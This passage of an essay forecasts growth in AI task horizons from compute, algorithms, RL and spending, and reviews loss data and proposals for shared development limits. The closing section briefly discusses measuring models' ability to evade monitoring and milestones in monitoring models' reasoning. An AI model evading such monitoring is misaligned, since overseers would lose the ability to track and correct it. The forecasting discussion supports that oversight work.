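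A roadmap also needs dates, with the requirements for each. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month of work (167 hours) in September 2027 and one year of work (2,000 hours) in October 2028. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms, including better methods for RL, improve tenfold a year. With the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured on open models, those two drivers add about 2.5 doublings a year. Higher spending per task would have to supply the rest. If each doubling takes four times the share of human cost, as in Redwood Research's illustration, the requirements are:

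| Requirement | One month of work, September 2027 | One further step to a year of work, October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 5 times a year | 0.8 doublings | 1.1 doublings |
| Algorithms, 10 times a year | 1.2 doublings | 1.6 doublings |
| Spending per task | 0.6 doublings, from 3% to 7% of human cost | 0.9 doublings, from 7% to 23% of human cost |
| Total | 2.6 doublings | 3.6 doublings |

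In the chip industry's colours, compute for 2027 would be yellow, because developers have plans and much of the money but not yet all the chips. Compute for late 2028 would be closer to red, since OpenAI's 2025 projections showed its compute growth slowing from about then. Spending per task would be white for both dates, because customers could afford an agent that costs 23% as much as a person. But one more tenfold step would raise that to about 70%, and an agent that fails half the time stops being worth paying for once it costs 50% as much as a person.

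In a public roadmap, algorithms, the largest item for both dates, would be red throughout. Nobody outside the developers can list the methods that will make training ten times as efficient by next winter, and the main public reason to expect them is that past researchers found comparable ones. Developers may know of promising methods from small experiments, so an internal roadmap could have more yellow cells.

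### Timelines models as partial roadmaps

Some forecasting models already contain parts of this. The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), links METR's time horizon to training compute and algorithmic progress, and accounts for AI speeding up research as it takes over more of the work. In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a model of the time until near-full automation of AI research and development.

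Both models state target dates and treat compute and research labour as separate inputs. The limits they include are mostly diminishing returns, where each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last. A reader who disagrees with a date can find the assumption behind it, which makes these models better than an extrapolated trend line. But both fold RL and run-time spending into broader quantities such as algorithmic progress. If RL ran out of good tasks, users would have to guess how much to lower the overall rate of progress.

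The compute model of Whitfill and colleagues covers fewer drivers but is closer to a chip roadmap in one respect. It gives a date when compute growth should slow and predicts what the horizon will do afterwards, so later data can prove it wrong. Ge and colleagues likewise date the halfway points of base and reasoning ability. These forecasts still lack a leading indicator for each driver, with a threshold at which the modeller would lower the forecast before the horizon slowed.

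### Tests that separate the drivers

The most informative tests hold one driver fixed while another changes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

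This design avoids two problems with METR's earlier trials, which compared developers working with and without AI. METR found that some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw results probably understated how much AI helped. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. The pilot gave everyone AI and counted only active human time.

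A 1.8-times speed-up on one easily scored task does not mean that research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. The test would be more useful if METR repeated it with each new model. Suppose the gain from one generation to the next shrank to 1.2 times, even though the program could still be improved a lot, while the horizon kept doubling at the same pace. Growing help from AI would then be a poor explanation for the trend.

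Some existing models already provide a comparison in which pretraining loss barely changed. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists OpenAI models' losses alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal pretraining losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. They came out over eight months, so their scores rose by about 15 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the best models since 2024. Anthropic therefore kept up with the trend for a while with almost no fall in pretraining loss, much as OpenAI did.

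The effect of lower loss is still uncertain. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If every fall of that size added ten points, the rate at which OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026 would add about 56 points a year, far more than any developer has achieved. So either equal falls in loss do not add equal numbers of points, or some of GPT-4.5's gain came from other improvements.

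Evaluators can hold run-time spending fixed by reporting each model's horizon at several token budgets. Suppose the headline horizon doubled every 3.6 months, but the horizon at 3% of human cost doubled every five months. The headline horizon would then double 3.3 times a year, but 0.9 of those doublings would come from higher spending and could not continue for long.

Testing models on tasks that developers can't easily train on, such as choosing a new research direction, would show how much of the growth depends on RL. Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* considers how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work to be the central question about METR's November update. Experts would need to score such work instead of marking it pass or fail, and test each generation of models on the same tasks.

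Epoch AI could start with the tasks Hong used from Epoch's own work. If scores on those tasks rose along with coding scores, the horizon's growth would be more likely to continue if RL slowed. If they stayed flat while the horizon kept doubling, growth would depend on developers finding new tasks that a program can grade.

Published losses could provide the earliest evidence on pretraining. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

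If 0.76 was OpenAI's lowest loss in November 2026, the date when it reaches 0.70 will depend heavily on whether the recent fall was a burst:

| Yearly fall in loss | When loss reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0.156, the pace since February 2026 | April 2027 |
| 0.05, roughly the average since late 2022 | Early 2028 |
| 0.022, the pace before February 2026 | August 2029 |

One new figure from OpenAI in mid-2027 could therefore rule out at least one of these paths. But even if OpenAI also published each model's training compute, as Raschka would like, outsiders could not convert a model's loss into a time horizon. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki does not claim to know which will appear next.

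### Proposals for shared measures

Pachocki and Kaplan want developers to share such figures mainly to pace AI development. Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Such a limit would work like a red cell in a chip roadmap, except that developers would have to stop there until they had a solution.

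Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage summarises them: loss does not show gains from RL, developers can change the figure by choosing different training methods or test formats, and a limit on loss would push them towards RL, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others.

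Pachocki's article also acknowledges the problem of gains outside pretraining. Based on Ivanov's figures for open models, a cap on loss could slow progress by at most half.

Comparing companies is difficult even if none of them tries to cheat. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens.

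A binding limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues want them to inspect training methods and data. Forecasters would need the same checks, because a loss manipulated to stay above a limit would be useless for predicting horizons.

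Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their compute. It includes Anthropic's own figures and a plan to let outside evaluators verify them. The compute measure would be especially useful for forecasting task length if it separated pretraining from RL, because the split would show when RL could no longer grow faster than the total compute budget.

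Developers will keep some details secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. But a forecaster does not need to know how a new training method works, because many of the roadmap's entries require only a growth rate or a share of spending. An independent evaluator could confirm those figures without publishing the methods behind them.
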